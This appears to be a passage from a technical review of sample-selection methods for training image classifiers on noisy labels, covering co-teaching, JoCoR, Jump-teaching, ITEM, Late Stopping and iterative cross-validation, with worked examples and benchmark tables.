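Pan and colleagues report that neither selection method was sensitive to which of the four warm-up lengths was used. *Efficient Adaptive Label Refinement for Label Noise Learning* (2025) likewise found that accuracy was largely stable across warm-ups of 20 to 40 epochs with 40% symmetric or asymmetric noise.

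In these tests, a wide range of warm-up lengths was acceptable for particular networks and training schedules. The tests didn't include very short or very long warm-ups, and the acceptable range can differ for another network. The small MNIST network that Baygorrea and Gomes trained had already reproduced half of its wrong labels by about epoch 20, so a warm-up of 30 epochs would have been far too long for it.

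A better warm-up length also cannot remove systematic errors that the network learns first. In the wolf example, small-loss selection after a short warm-up keeps only snow pictures, with a precision of 53%. After a very long warm-up, the network has also memorized the wolves on grass, and its loss is near zero on all 100 images labeled "wolf". Selecting the 60 with the smallest loss is then little better than selecting at random, so precision returns to about 60%, the same as with no selection.

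## Whether a second network corrects the first

A partner network can catch the mistakes that remain after the warm-up only if it makes different ones. Han and colleagues expected different starting weights to be enough to make the two networks' mistakes differ.

How much a partner can help depends on how many mistakes the two networks share. With two classes, networks A and B disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, so

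disagreement = A's error rate + B's error rate − 2 × (share of examples that both get wrong).

Suppose each network misclassifies 20% of the examples. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of the examples, they disagree on 32%, and B is right on 80% of A's errors. If both are wrong on 15%, they disagree on 10%, and B is right on 25% of A's errors. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) uses the same formula to compare one model with the consensus of many. Differing biases don't harm the consensus, but a bias that most of the models share becomes an error of the consensus.

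Label noise can give even ideal networks a shared bias. Suppose 40% of huskies are labeled "wolf", while wolves are always labeled correctly. A blurred picture with a 20% chance of showing a wolf then has a 52% chance of being labeled "wolf", so any network that has learned the noisy labels well will predict "wolf". *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* shows that this bias disappears when both classes have the same error rate. It also points out that held-out data with the same noise can't reveal the bias.

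### How the two networks converge

In *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?* (2019), Yu, Han and colleagues measured whether the two networks in co-teaching stay different. They trained pairs of three-layer networks on MNIST ten times and tracked the distance between the two networks' predicted probabilities. Under co-teaching, this distance shrank steadily. They concluded that the second network gradually loses its value, and that co-teaching ends up working like self-paced MentorNet, in which a single network selects its own examples.

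The exchange itself seems to contribute to the convergence. In *Agreement or Disagreement in Noise-tolerant Mutual Learning?*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of networks with and without the exchange on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 20% pair flipping. With the exchange, the networks' predictions became more alike as training went on, and accuracy held up better.

Two networks that both become accurate must agree more often, so convergence is not a bad sign in itself. Neither group measured how many of the remaining mistakes the networks shared. Liu and colleagues also plotted co-teaching's accuracy against the distance between the networks' predictions. Accuracy first rose with distance and then fell, and they concluded that some disagreement is useful but too much is harmful. They call their findings lemmas, although the evidence is experimental.

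MLC adds a penalty that grows as the two networks' weights get closer together. However, different weights don't guarantee different predictions, because reordering a network's hidden units, along with their connections, changes its weights but not its output. MLC also corrects labels during training, so its good results don't show how much the penalty helps.

Another way to keep two networks different is to train them on different data. *CrossSplit* (2022) randomly divides the training set in half, as noisy cross-validation does, and trains one network on the labels of each half. Each network also sees the other half's images without their labels, so it can't memorize those labels. This protects against random errors but not systematic ones.

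### Training only where the networks disagree

Yu and colleagues' remedy, Co-teaching+, combines co-teaching with Decoupling's selection rule. Both networks predict the class of every image in a mini-batch and keep only the images on which they disagree. Each network then selects the small-loss examples from these, and its partner trains on them.

When two networks predict different classes for an example, at most one of them can match the given label. Among such examples, those with a low loss for A are therefore mostly ones where A predicts the label and B does not. Co-teaching+ trains B on these examples, which B has not yet learned, and leaves out those on which the two networks agree. Yu and colleagues compare this to two students revising together, who gain most if they are good at different subjects.

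In experiments by Yu and colleagues, the two networks remained different, and Co-teaching+ was usually more accurate than co-teaching. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 small training images in 200 classes, its accuracy was 41.19% with 50% symmetric noise, compared with 37.09% for co-teaching. With 45% pair flipping it was slightly less accurate, at 26.54% compared with 27.41%. Co-teaching+ also needed a long initial period of ordinary co-teaching on the harder data, which lasted for the first 100 of 200 epochs on Tiny-ImageNet.

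The drawback of Co-teaching+ is that it keeps few examples, because it selects only from those on which the two networks disagree. If they disagree on 26 images in a mini-batch of 128 and the noise rate is 50%, Co-teaching would keep 64 images, but Co-teaching+ would keep only 13, all of them hard for at least one network.

### Rewarding agreement

Wei, Feng and colleagues (2020) took the opposite approach in *Combating Noisy Labels by Agreement*. (This is not the Wei whose group collected the human labels for CIFAR-10.) They argue that two different models will agree on the correct label of most examples but are unlikely to agree on the same wrong one. On this view, agreement is evidence that a label is correct, and training should encourage the models to agree.

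Their method, JoCoR, trains both networks with one joint loss:

joint loss = (1 − λ) × (sum of the two cross-entropy losses) + λ × (distance between the two predictions).

The distance is a symmetric form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. JoCoR selects the examples with the smallest joint loss and trains both networks on them, so the networks do not exchange examples.

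Suppose JoCoR is comparing two images in a two-class task, with λ set to 0.5. The two networks give the first image's label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, and both give the second image's label 0.52. The cross-entropy losses add up to 1.31 for each image, but the distance between the networks' predictions is 1.83 for the first and 0 for the second. The joint losses are therefore 1.57 and 0.65, so JoCoR would select the second image before the first because the networks agree on it, even though neither is confident about its label.

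Wei and colleagues compared the three methods using the same small convolutional network. Their asymmetric noise affected only half of the classes, so a 40% error rate in those classes means that about 20% of all labels were wrong.

| Data and noise | Co-teaching | Co-teaching+ | JoCoR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 20% | 78.23% | 78.71% | 85.73% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 50% | 71.30% | 57.05% | 79.41% |
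| CIFAR-10, symmetric 80% | 26.58% | 24.19% | 27.78% |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric 40% | 73.78% | 68.84% | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 20% | 43.73% | 49.27% | 53.01% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 50% | 34.96% | 40.04% | 43.49% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 80% | 15.15% | 13.44% | 15.49% |
| CIFAR-100, asymmetric 40% | 28.35% | 33.62% | 32.70% |

JoCoR was best in seven of the eight settings, but it had an advantage because the researchers chose λ with a correctly labeled validation set and ran the other methods with their default settings. Co-teaching+ did well on CIFAR-100 except at 80% noise, but fell 14 points behind co-teaching on CIFAR-10 with 50% noise. This may be because networks disagree more often with 100 classes, which leaves more examples to train on. That can't be the whole explanation, because Co-teaching+ also beat co-teaching at 20% and 50% noise on MNIST, which has only ten classes.

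Wei and colleagues blame the shortage of examples for the failures at very high noise. They also found that Co-teaching+ selected far more mislabeled examples than co-teaching did. In Liu and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, Co-teaching+ peaked at 72.03% accuracy, nearly the same as co-teaching's peak, but ended at 51.07%, while co-teaching ended at 69.37%. Keeping two networks different evidently does not stop them from memorizing wrong labels.

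JoCoR's assumption can also fail when most wrong labels go to one particular class, because two networks can then easily agree on a wrong label. With 45% pair flipping on CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues measured 45.08% for JoCoR and 52.78% for co-teaching. On MNIST with the same noise, however, JoCoR was slightly ahead, with 90.18% compared with 88.40%.

Wei and colleagues also tested how much each part of JoCoR contributes under 50% symmetric noise. With λ set to 0, the networks still selected examples by the sum of their losses, but the training loss no longer rewarded agreement. This version was about as accurate as co-teaching, and its selections were cleaner, so summing the two networks' losses can replace co-teaching's exchange of selected examples. Accuracy still peaked and then fell, as it did for co-teaching and for a single network with small-loss selection. With the agreement term,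 accuracy on MNIST hardly fell. The term may work mainly by making memorization harder, since when only one network fits a wrong label, its prediction moves away from the other's and the term penalizes the difference.

### An earlier state of the same network

Ji and colleagues looked for disagreement within a single network. They measured the overlap between two selections as the number of examples in both, divided by the number in at least one. If two selections of 70 images have 60 in common, the overlap is 60/80, or 0.75. On CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, co-teaching's two networks made selections that overlapped much more than the selections one network made in different epochs.

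Two differences make this comparison less direct. Co-teaching's networks rank the same mini-batches, but a single network gets newly shuffled mini-batches in each epoch, so it may keep an image near the cutoff in one epoch and drop it in the next only because the other images in the batch have changed. Ji and colleagues also measured the overlap using a three-layer network, which is much smaller than the networks in their main experiments.

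Their method, Jump-teaching, uses the differences between epochs through a "jump-update". It stores one entry for each training image, marking it as clean or mislabeled. Whenever an image comes up:

1. The network makes a new judgement about the label but does not use it yet.
2. It trains on the image only if the stored entry, from the previous epoch, marks the image as clean.
3. The new judgement replaces the stored one.

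The network thus trains on choices that an earlier state of itself made. To compare update rules, Ji and colleagues used co-teaching's small-loss selection and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 80% symmetric noise, after a warm-up of one epoch. The cross-update was only slightly better than the self-update, while the jump-update was far better than both. An earlier version of the paper by Ji and colleagues gives figures for more noise levels:

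| CIFAR-10 noise | One network, self-update | Two networks, cross-update | One network, jump-update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric 20% | 88.55% | 91.23% | 91.52% |
| Symmetric 50% | 84.39% | 87.94% | 87.82% |
| Symmetric 80% | 43.21% | 47.69% | 74.24% |
| Symmetric 90% | 15.88% | 18.40% | 38.41% |
| Asymmetric 40% | 78.27% | 85.24% | 85.99% |

A second network helped in every case, by 2.5 to 7 points. The largest gain was under asymmetric noise, where one would expect the networks to share more mistakes. But a single network with delayed choices (the jump-update) did just as well at moderate noise levels and much better at extreme ones. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-100, though the jump-update had a smaller advantage at 80% noise, with 26.55% compared with 20.08% for two networks.

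Delay can't correct every error, because a network that has learned that snow means "wolf" had probably learned it one epoch earlier too. Longer delays didn't help either. At 80% noise, accuracy fell from 82.8% with the shortest jump to 79.8% with the longest, which was 30 times as long. Even with the jump-update, the share of clean examples in the selection declined over roughly the last 50 of 200 epochs, as the network began to fit wrong labels.

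### Counting errors

Ji and colleagues explain the advantage by counting how often an error can feed back into the network that made it, which they call "error flow". With co-teaching's mini-batches and 200 epochs, they would count about 78,000 rounds of feedback for a self-update. A cross-update splits the flow between two networks, leaving about 39,000 rounds in each part. For the jump-update, they follow each image separately and count 100 rounds, because training on an image affects its stored judgement in the next epoch, and that judgement affects training in the epoch after that.

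This accounting is a heuristic. It assumes that harm is proportional to the number of rounds, without deriving how much any one mistake changes the weights. It also counts rounds differently for the two methods. Each image comes up once per epoch under a self-update too, so following images separately would give 200 rounds, only twice as many as for the jump-update. The images aren't really separate either, since they all change the same weights.

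The results don't match the counts either. The cross-update has nearly 400 times as many rounds as the jump-update, yet the two were equally accurate at 50% noise. Accuracy was also lower when 30% of selections took effect than when 50% did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if harm were proportional to the number of rounds. Ji and colleagues acknowledge in the earlier version that with too few rounds, the selection changes too slowly and the network overfits.

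Another of their experiments gives better evidence that a network's own choices are harmful. They let only 10% of new selections take effect and compared three ways of making the initial selection. A random selection led to much higher accuracy than one the network made in its second epoch, even though the random selection contained more wrong labels. The best initial selection came from judgements updated during the warm-up. A random selection isn't biased towards the wrong labels the network has begun to fit, and this seems to matter more than its lower precision.

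### The full method and its cost

Jump-teaching also replaces small-loss selection with a new criterion. Each class gets a code, such as 32 values that are +1 or −1, and any two codes differ in half of their positions. An extra part of the network predicts the code, which gives a separate loss for each position. If an image of a cat is labeled "dog" and the network predicts the cat code, the loss is low in the 16 positions where the two codes match and high in the other 16. For a clean example, all 32 losses are low. Jump-teaching therefore keeps an example if its losses vary very little, or if the network's ordinary prediction matches the label. This selection doesn't require a noise rate or a ranking of the examples.

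Ji and colleagues tested the two changes separately with 50% symmetric noise:

| Selection criterion | CIFAR-10, without jump-update | CIFAR-10, with jump-update | CIFAR-100, without jump-update | CIFAR-100, with jump-update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small loss | 59.94% | 69.26% | 35.25% | 36.15% |
| New criterion | 72.70% | 84.93% | 48.64% | 51.11% |

On CIFAR-10, the jump-update added 9 to 12 points and the new criterion added 13 to 16. On CIFAR-100, the jump-update added less than 3 points, so nearly all of the improvement came from the criterion.

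In the main comparison on CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, standard training reached 62.4% accuracy, co-teaching 67.3%, Co-teaching+ 61.8% and Jump-teaching 92.2%. The 25-point lead over co-teaching probably overstates Jump-teaching's advantage, because co-teaching reached 87.94% at the same noise level with a similar network in the earlier version's test of update rules. Jump-teaching also trains on more heavily altered copies of the images. Without them, its accuracy in the earlier version fell from 92.11% to 89.59% at 50% noise, and from 82.81% to 74.94% at 80%.

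Co-teaching's accuracy varies just as much in other papers. On CIFAR-100 with 40% instance-dependent noise, Ji and colleagues measured 23.21% for co-teaching, 41.15% for standard training and 68.85% for Jump-teaching. Yuan and colleagues reported 59.52% for co-teaching with the same data set, kind of noise and noise rate. Because results differ this much between papers, comparisons within one experiment are more informative than rankings that combine published results.

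The extra time and memory that a second network requires are easier to establish. Co-teaching processed 1,810 images a second during training and had a peak memory use of 1.53 GB, compared with 4,160 images a second and 0.68 GB for standard training. Jump-teaching processed 4,070 images a second and used 0.70 GB.

A second network also adds little to DivideMix, which still learns from the images it rejects. On CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, removing the second network lowered accuracy from 94.4% to 93.3%. The exchange alone doesn't account for even this small loss, because DivideMix also uses both networks to produce new labels. With the jump-update, the single network reached 94.0%. At 90% noise, the jump-update raised the single network's accuracy from 73.2% to 79.3%, above the original pair's 75.4%. On CIFAR-100 with 50% noise, the single network stayed at 71.7% with the jump-update,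 below the pair's 74.2%.

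## Correct examples that selection discards

In the wolf example, both methods discarded the 15 wolves on grass, although their labels were correct. Selectors often make this mistake. A network takes longer to learn a picture that is unusual for its class or could almost belong to another, so the picture's loss stays high for a while, as a mislabeled picture's does.

Label precision does not count discarded clean examples, and label recall counts all clean examples equally. Suppose a data set contains 1,000 correctly labeled dogs, 50 of them hairless. A selector that keeps only the other 950 has 100% precision and 95% recall for dogs, but a network trained on its selection gets no examples of hairless dogs.

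Pan and colleagues tested selection on CIFAR-10 with its original labels, which contain very few errors. Standard training reached 94.45% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 92.85% with DivideMix's selector, which fits two bell curves to the losses and keeps the examples that probably belong to the lower-loss curve.

### Classes that shrink during training

The correct examples that selection discards can come mostly from particular classes, even when all classes start with the same number of images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Bias in Sample Selection* reports an experiment that trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with 60% symmetric noise. Each class has 500 training images, of which about 200 keep their correct label, so a perfect selector would keep about 200 per class. Small-loss selection kept more and more images from the classes it already favored ("head" classes) and fewer and fewer from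 the others ("tail" classes).

They scored the selection separately for each class k, using the F-score:

F_k = 2 × P_k × R_k / (P_k + R_k)

Here P_k is the label precision among the selected examples labeled k, and R_k is the label recall for class k. If a selector keeps 150 images labeled "otter" and 120 of them are among the 200 correctly labeled otter images, precision is 0.8, recall is 0.6 and the F-score is 0.69. A selector that keeps only a few safe images gets a low score, because even perfect precision with 10% recall gives an F-score of only 0.18.

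Between epochs 100 and 200, the F-score rose in head classes and fell in tail classes. The same happened with the selection rule that *Self-Filtering* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2022) proposed to protect examples near class boundaries. The rule drops an example if the network recently predicted its given label and then switched to another.

The researchers attribute this to the same feedback loop that preserves individual mistakes. The network learns little about a class with few selected images, so the next selection is no better.

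### Voting layers and extra sampling

Their remedy, ITEM, changes both how examples are selected and how training uses them. The network has a shared body that computes image features and several alternative final layers, five in the CIFAR experiments. At each step, the training program picks one final layer at random to train, and the others act as "experts" that select its examples. An example counts as clean only if every expert selects it. This is meant to stop a layer from training on examples it selected itself, although in the published pseudocode all the layers select examples, including the one about to train.

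Requiring a unanimous vote makes selection stricter, so it could discard even more hard examples. If four independent experts each kept 80% of the hard clean examples in a class, only about 41% would get all four votes. ITEM's experts share most of their weights, so they should agree more often than independent experts would, but they are also more likely to make the same mistakes.

The second part of ITEM deals with the imbalance directly by drawing two mini-batches from the selected examples. In the first, each class appears in proportion to its share w of the selection. In the second, its weight is proportional to (1 − w)^(β − 1), where β is 2 in the main description. If one class makes up 3% of the selection and another 0.3%, the larger class appears ten times as often in the first batch. In the second, their weights are 0.97 and 0.997, so they appear almost equally often. The program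 then blends each image and its label from one batch with an image and its label from the other, a technique called MixUp.

Extra sampling repeats images the selector has kept and can't directly bring back those it rejected. But it helps the network learn the small classes, which should lower its losses on their other clean images, so that later selections include more of them. With ITEM, F-scores on CIFAR-100 rose in all classes during training.

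The researchers removed each part in turn to see how much it contributed:

| Version | CIFAR-10, symmetric 40% | CIFAR-100, symmetric 40% | CIFAR-10, human labels | CIFAR-100, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ITEM | 92.81% | 74.90% | 91.15% | 69.72% |
| Without the experts | 90.75% | 73.01% | 89.72% | 68.19% |
| Without the extra sampling | 88.77% | 71.09% | 87.66% | 68.24% |
| Without MixUp | 91.19% | 72.50% | 89.90% | 69.10% |

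The sampling mattered most in three of the four cases, by 3.5 to 4 points. On CIFAR-100 with human labels, it contributed about as much as the experts. Because the extra final layers are small, ITEM with three experts took 1.6 hours to train on CIFAR-10, the same as standard training, while co-teaching took 4.2 hours.

*XMix* (2026) tries to recover rejected examples by looking for more clean ones among the images whose features are closest to those of a selected image. It searches twice as many neighbors for the class with the fewest selected images.

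Class imbalance does more damage if the data start out imbalanced. A further test of ITEM used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 whose largest class was 10 or 100 times the size of the smallest. Co-teaching was less accurate than standard training in 18 of 20 settings. On the more imbalanced version of CIFAR-10 with 50% noise, co-teaching reached 22.85% accuracy, compared with 38.71% for standard training and 67.28% for ITEM.

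### Rare classes in medical images

Medical data sets are often imbalanced because some diseases are much rarer than others. The benchmark by Ma and colleagues compares ten methods for noisy labels with standard training on seven medical data sets. PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, has classes of similar size. Three others, which show skin lesions, blood cells and organs in CT scans, have classes of unequal size. The researchers added artificial noise to the labels in these four. The other three, two sets of retinal photographs and one of chest X-rays, contain real labeling errors.

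The instance-dependent noise was created by training a network on the correctly labeled test images and using its predictions to choose wrong labels for the training images. An image was most likely to get the wrong label to which this network gave the highest probability. Such errors should be harder for another network to detect than random ones.

They ranked the methods by accuracy over the last five epochs, averaged over three runs. Co-teaching and DISC had the highest averages across all three kinds of noise (symmetric, instance-dependent and real). DISC keeps an example if the network's confidence in its label exceeds a threshold that adapts to that example, and it relabels some of the rest. But SCE and CDR did best on the data sets with real errors, which are the closest to medical practice. Both methods keep every example and limit how strongly the network can fit wrong labels. Co-teaching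 was less accurate than standard training on all three of these data sets, by 8.1, 3.2 and 1.8 points, despite its high overall average.

The skin lesions in DermaMNIST show how this can happen. With 20% instance-dependent noise, co-teaching reached 73.08% accuracy and standard training 79.97%. Co-teaching treated the seven classes very differently:

| Class | Clean examples kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
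| The largest class | Almost all | About the same as standard training |
| Two small classes | None after the early epochs | Zero |
| The other four classes | Most, along with many mislabeled ones | Mostly below standard training |

Selection discarded the clean examples of the two small classes because they had higher losses than most mislabeled examples. Without them, neither network could learn to recognize those classes.

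Even in the largest class, keeping nearly every clean example did not improve on standard training, because the selected examples also included many mislabeled ones with low losses. Some of these were images of the largest class labeled as another class. DISC was the most accurate method on the largest class because it relabeled such images, but it too discarded every clean example of one small class.

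At 50% noise, co-teaching scored 65.65%, compared with 55.43% for standard training. The benefit of removing wrong labels outweighed the loss of clean examples at this noise level, although co-teaching still did worse than standard training in most classes other than the largest.

DermaMNIST alone can't show that class size is the cause, since its rare lesions might also be harder to recognize. Ma and colleagues therefore removed images from PathMNIST until its largest class was 100 times the size of its smallest. On the original version with 20% noise, co-teaching and DISC beat standard training in every class. On the imbalanced version, both methods still had higher overall accuracy than standard training (87.58% for co-teaching against 82.53%) but did worse on the small classes. Both versions contain the same kinds of image, so the change in class sizes must be responsible.

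One possible remedy is to rank examples separately within each label. Ma and colleagues instead set the confidence thresholds in DISC and DivideMix for each class according to its size. Together with two changes to the training loss, this raised DISC's accuracy on the three data sets with real errors by 9 to 14 points. They did not test the thresholds alone, so some or all of the gain may come from the loss changes. Their printed formula also gives the smallest class the threshold meant for large classes, presumably by mistake.

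### When the network learns an example

Balancing the classes doesn't help with rare examples inside a class, such as the hairless dogs. For these, a selector needs a signal other than the current loss. *Late Stopping* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2023) uses learning time, the epoch by which the network consistently predicts an example's given label. Hard clean examples share at least some patterns with other examples, so the network should learn them before it memorizes most wrong labels.

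Many selectors start with a small, safe selection. Late Stopping starts with all the data and removes a little at a time:

1. Train a network and record when it learns each example.
2. Stop when it has learned a set share of the examples, such as 95%, and remove the rest.
3. Train a new network on the remaining examples, and repeat until the total share removed reaches the noise rate.

Training continues long after test accuracy has begun to fall. This doesn't harm the selection as long as the order in which the model learns examples still separates clean ones from mislabeled ones.

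Yuan and colleagues tested how well learning time and loss identify the examples to remove. They ranked 45,000 images, 40% of them mislabeled, by each measure and examined the last 5,000. The table shows how many of these were mislabeled:

| Data and noise | Highest loss | Longest learning time |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 91.54% | 99.94% |
| CIFAR-10, instance-dependent | 77.28% | 99.30% |
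| CIFAR-100, symmetric | 84.68% | 98.86% |
| CIFAR-100, instance-dependent | 42.56% | 91.76% |

In the last row, removing the images with the highest loss would discard about 2,870 clean ones, hardly better than choosing at random. Removing those with the longest learning time would discard about 410. The comparison may understate how well loss works, because both rankings come from the same long training run and loss works best early in training.

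When Late Stopping reduced the noise rate from 40% to 20%, it discarded only 0.3% of the clean images in CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise, but 8% in CIFAR-100 with instance-dependent noise.

The gain in final accuracy is less certain. On CIFAR-100 with 40% instance-dependent noise, Yuan and colleagues list 59.28% for Late Stopping and 45.69% for co-teaching, but they took the other methods' results from earlier papers. In later experiments on Early Cutting, by the same lead author, Late Stopping led by only about 2 points.

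Late Stopping fails on mislabeled images that look like typical members of the wrong class. When Yuan and colleagues restored the true labels of the mislabeled images that the method had kept, the network took longer to learn them, and their average place in the ranking moved from about 22,300 to 28,500. The method still removes some clean examples of rare kinds, especially if each round removes a large share of the data. Smaller steps improve accuracy but require more rounds, and training on CIFAR-100 already took 9.5 hours, compared with 3.3 for co-teaching. Choosing when to stop also requires the noise rate.

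### Whether confidence in the label is rising

Pan and colleagues' confidence tracking looks for clean examples that the network has not yet learned but is beginning to. For each class c other than the given label, it records the confidence gap after every epoch t:

gap_c(t) = probability of the given label − probability of class c

Suppose a picture of a dog is correctly labeled. During the warm-up, the network raises its probability for "dog" from 0.10 to 0.30 and for "cat" from 0.35 to 0.40. The network still predicts "cat", and the loss is 1.20, so a small-loss selector may well reject the picture. But the gap between the two probabilities has narrowed from 0.25 to 0.10. If the picture showed a cat, the probability of "cat" would normally rise faster than that of "dog", and the gap would widen.

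The probabilities fluctuate, so confidence tracking uses the Mann–Kendall test to check for a steady trend. The test compares every pair of epochs and counts how often the gap is larger in the later one. After 30 epochs there are 435 pairs, and at the 1% significance level used in the main experiments, the gap must be larger in at least 284 of them. An example passes only if its gap to every other class meets this threshold. The final selection contains every example that passes this test or is chosen by another selector, so confidence tracking can only add examples.

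Pan and colleagues combined it with four selectors. These are averages over four kinds of noise on CIFAR-100, first without and then with confidence tracking:

| Selector | Judges an example by | Label recall | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMM (from DivideMix) | Its loss | 69.3% → 82.4% | 64.8% → 67.0% |
| FINE | How well its features match its labeled class | 86.1% → 93.1% | 59.0% → 60.4% |
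| AUM | The average lead of its label over other classes | 84.1% → 85.6% | 65.1% → 65.9% |
| DIST | A separate confidence threshold for each example | 84.8% → 90.3% | 66.5% → 67.4% |

Reported precision stayed about the same. The gains were larger for asymmetric noise and human errors than for symmetric noise, where selecting by loss already works well. With GMM, accuracy rose by 3.6 points under 40% asymmetric noise but by 1.2 points under 50% symmetric noise. With DIST, there was almost nothing to gain under symmetric noise. On CIFAR-10 with the original labels, confidence tracking raised GMM's accuracy from 92.85% to 93.49%, recovering about 40% of the accuracy lost to selection.

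High recall alone doesn't ensure an accurate network, however. FINE kept the largest share of clean examples but produced the least accurate networks, presumably because it also kept more mislabeled examples.

Confidence tracking works only if the correct label is the most common one in each class and there are enough epochs before memorization begins. If a network fits wrong labels within the first few epochs, their confidence gaps rise too. Pan and colleagues suggest recording predictions more often when this happens, which takes more computation. They also warn that selection methods may treat uncommon items as label errors.

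Selecting examples by learning time or by tracking confidence would also discard the wolves on grass. A network that has learned the false rule about snow grows more confident that these wolves are huskies, so both methods would treat their correct labels as errors.

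## What changes when selection is repeated or combined

A single pass of noisy cross-validation rejects many correctly labeled examples. At 50% symmetric noise, it rejects half of them if the network copies the noise. Chen and colleagues repeat the pass to recover some of these examples, then use the selected set in co-teaching. Each repetition reconsiders every rejected example, so it can also select mislabeled ones that were previously excluded.

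### Iterative noisy cross-validation

The iterative version divides the training data into a selected set, which starts empty, and a candidate set, which starts with everything. Each round has five steps:

1. Split the candidates at random into two halves, C₁ and C₂.
2. Train a new network on the selected set together with C₁.
3. Use it to predict the class of every example in C₂. Mark the examples whose label matches the prediction for selection and those with the highest loss for removal.
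4. Train another new network on the selected set together with C₂, and mark the examples in C₁ in the same way.
5. Move the matching examples to the selected set and delete the ones marked for removal.

The number of deleted examples is r times the number selected. Chen and colleagues set r to 0, which deletes nothing, or to ε/(1 − ε), where ε is the noise rate they estimate in the first round. At 50% noise, the second setting deletes one example for each one selected.

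The first round is the single-pass method. From the second round on, the networks train on cleaner data because their training set includes the selected examples. The single-pass formulas give a rough estimate of how much this helps. The example here has 50,000 images in ten equal classes with 50% symmetric noise, omits the removal step, and assumes that each network copies the noise in its training data.

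The first round selects 12,500 of the 25,000 clean images and 1,389 of the 25,000 mislabeled ones. About 65% of the remaining 36,111 candidates are mislabeled.

In round two, each network trains on the 13,889 selected images and half of the candidates. About 41% of these labels are wrong, so the network predicts the true class for 59% of the held-out images. The round adds about 7,340 clean images and 1,080 mislabeled ones. Label recall rises from 50% to 79%, while label precision slips from 90% to 89%. The same calculation for further rounds gives:

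| Round | Noise in the training data | Clean images added | Mislabeled images added | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 12,500 | 1,389 | 90% | 50% |
| 2 | 41% | 7,340 | 1,080 | 89% | 79% |
| 3 | 38% | 3,200 | 950 | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 37% | 1,230 | 890 | 85% | 97% |
| 5 | 37% | 460 | 860 | 83% | 99% |

When Chen and colleagues ran four rounds on CIFAR-10 at this noise level, precision and recall were both about 90%. Precision was higher than in the table, probably because they used the briefly trained ResNet-32, which reproduces fewer of the wrong labels. Recall was lower. The calculation assumes that every clean image has an equal and independent chance of being selected in each round, but an unusual image that one network misclassifies will often be misclassified by the next one too.

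Removal may also have lowered recall, since a clean image that has been removed can't be selected later. When r is set to ε/(1 − ε) and the estimate of ε is correct, the number of selected images can't exceed the number of clean images in the data. If the two numbers are equal, precision and recall are also equal, because both divide the number of clean images selected by the same total. The measured values are as expected for this setting.

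### Why accepted errors stay and later rounds stop paying

An accepted example is never reconsidered. Every later network trains on it, so none makes a held-out prediction for it. A cat labeled "dog" that is accepted in round one can therefore start the same feedback loop as in a self-update. The repeated ten-fold cross-validation of Wen and colleagues avoids this problem by making five held-out predictions for every example before selection. Early Cutting also rechecks examples it has already selected.

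Deletion is also permanent. In the wolf example, the network confidently predicts "husky" for the images of wolves on grass, so their correct labels have the highest losses and these images are deleted first.

Later rounds add fewer clean images because few are left. In the calculation above, 90% of the images added in round one are clean, compared with 58% in round four and 35% in round five. The training data also stop getting cleaner because they still include half of the increasingly noisy candidates. If no images were removed, the selected set would eventually include the entire original data set.

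This point comes earlier with asymmetric noise. At a noise rate of 40%, the formulas give a precision of 69% after one round. Only 63% of the images added in round two are clean, and only half of those added in round three. After round three, recall is 95% but precision is 65%, not much better than the 60% in the original data.

Practitioners can't measure these precisions on real data, but they can measure the share of candidates that each round accepts. With 50% symmetric noise, this share falls from 28% in round one to 9% in round four and 6% in round five. A round would still accept about 4% of candidates if no clean images were left, so a share close to 4% is a sign to stop. Under 40% asymmetric noise, a round would accept about 37% of candidates even if all of them were mislabeled, so interpreting the share requires some idea of which classes mislabeled images are assigned to. Chen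 and colleagues used four rounds without tuning the number. Four rounds require training eight networks for 50 epochs each before the final training begins.

### Selecting again from the whole data set

When selection is repeated, earlier choices don't have to be permanent. In *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, Shen and Sanghavi (2018) alternate between keeping the fraction α of all examples with the lowest loss under the current model and retraining the model on only those examples. An example left out of one round can return in the next, and one that was kept can be dropped.

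They prove that this works for linear regression, in which the model predicts a number as a weighted sum of an example's features. Clean examples follow one true set of weights, apart from small random variation, and the outputs of the bad examples can be anything. Suppose the share of clean examples is above a certain threshold, α is smaller than that share, and there are enough examples. Then, with high probability,

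distance to the true weights after a round ≤ ½ × (distance before the round) + s,

where s depends on the size of the random variation. If the distance starts at 8 and s is 0.1, the bound falls to 4.1, 2.15 and 1.18 in the first three rounds and then levels off at 0.2. Most of the benefit therefore comes early. More data would not remove the remaining error, as Shen and Sanghavi confirmed in simulations. When the bad outputs are random rather than arbitrary, the factor of ½ itself shrinks as the model improves, so the error falls even faster.

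Their other theorem covers data made up of several groups, each of which follows its own rule. The method converges to one group's rule if α is smaller than that group's share of the data and the starting model is sufficiently closer to that rule than to the others. A smaller α requires a closer start. The theorem doesn't require the rule to be correct, so a model that starts near a consistent error can converge to it. The theorem is about regression, but it matches the wolf example, where the first model has already learned that snow means "wolf".

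Shen and Sanghavi also tested the method on neural networks, starting each round with new random weights. They used 5% of the MNIST digits and set the share of examples to keep five percentage points below the true clean share. Their "systematic" errors are asymmetric noise, and their random errors are symmetric noise.

| Wrong labels | No selection | One round | Five rounds | Training on clean examples only |
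|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic, 40% | 66.69% | 74.29% | 84.98% | 92.44% |
| Systematic, 30% | 80.74% | 84.07% | 89.19% | 92.82% |
| Systematic, 20% | 89.91% | 91.38% | 91.93% | 92.93% |
| Random, 50% | 88.59% | 89.13% | 90.16% | 92.14% |
| Random, 30% | 91.18% | 90.28% | 91.12% | 92.82% |

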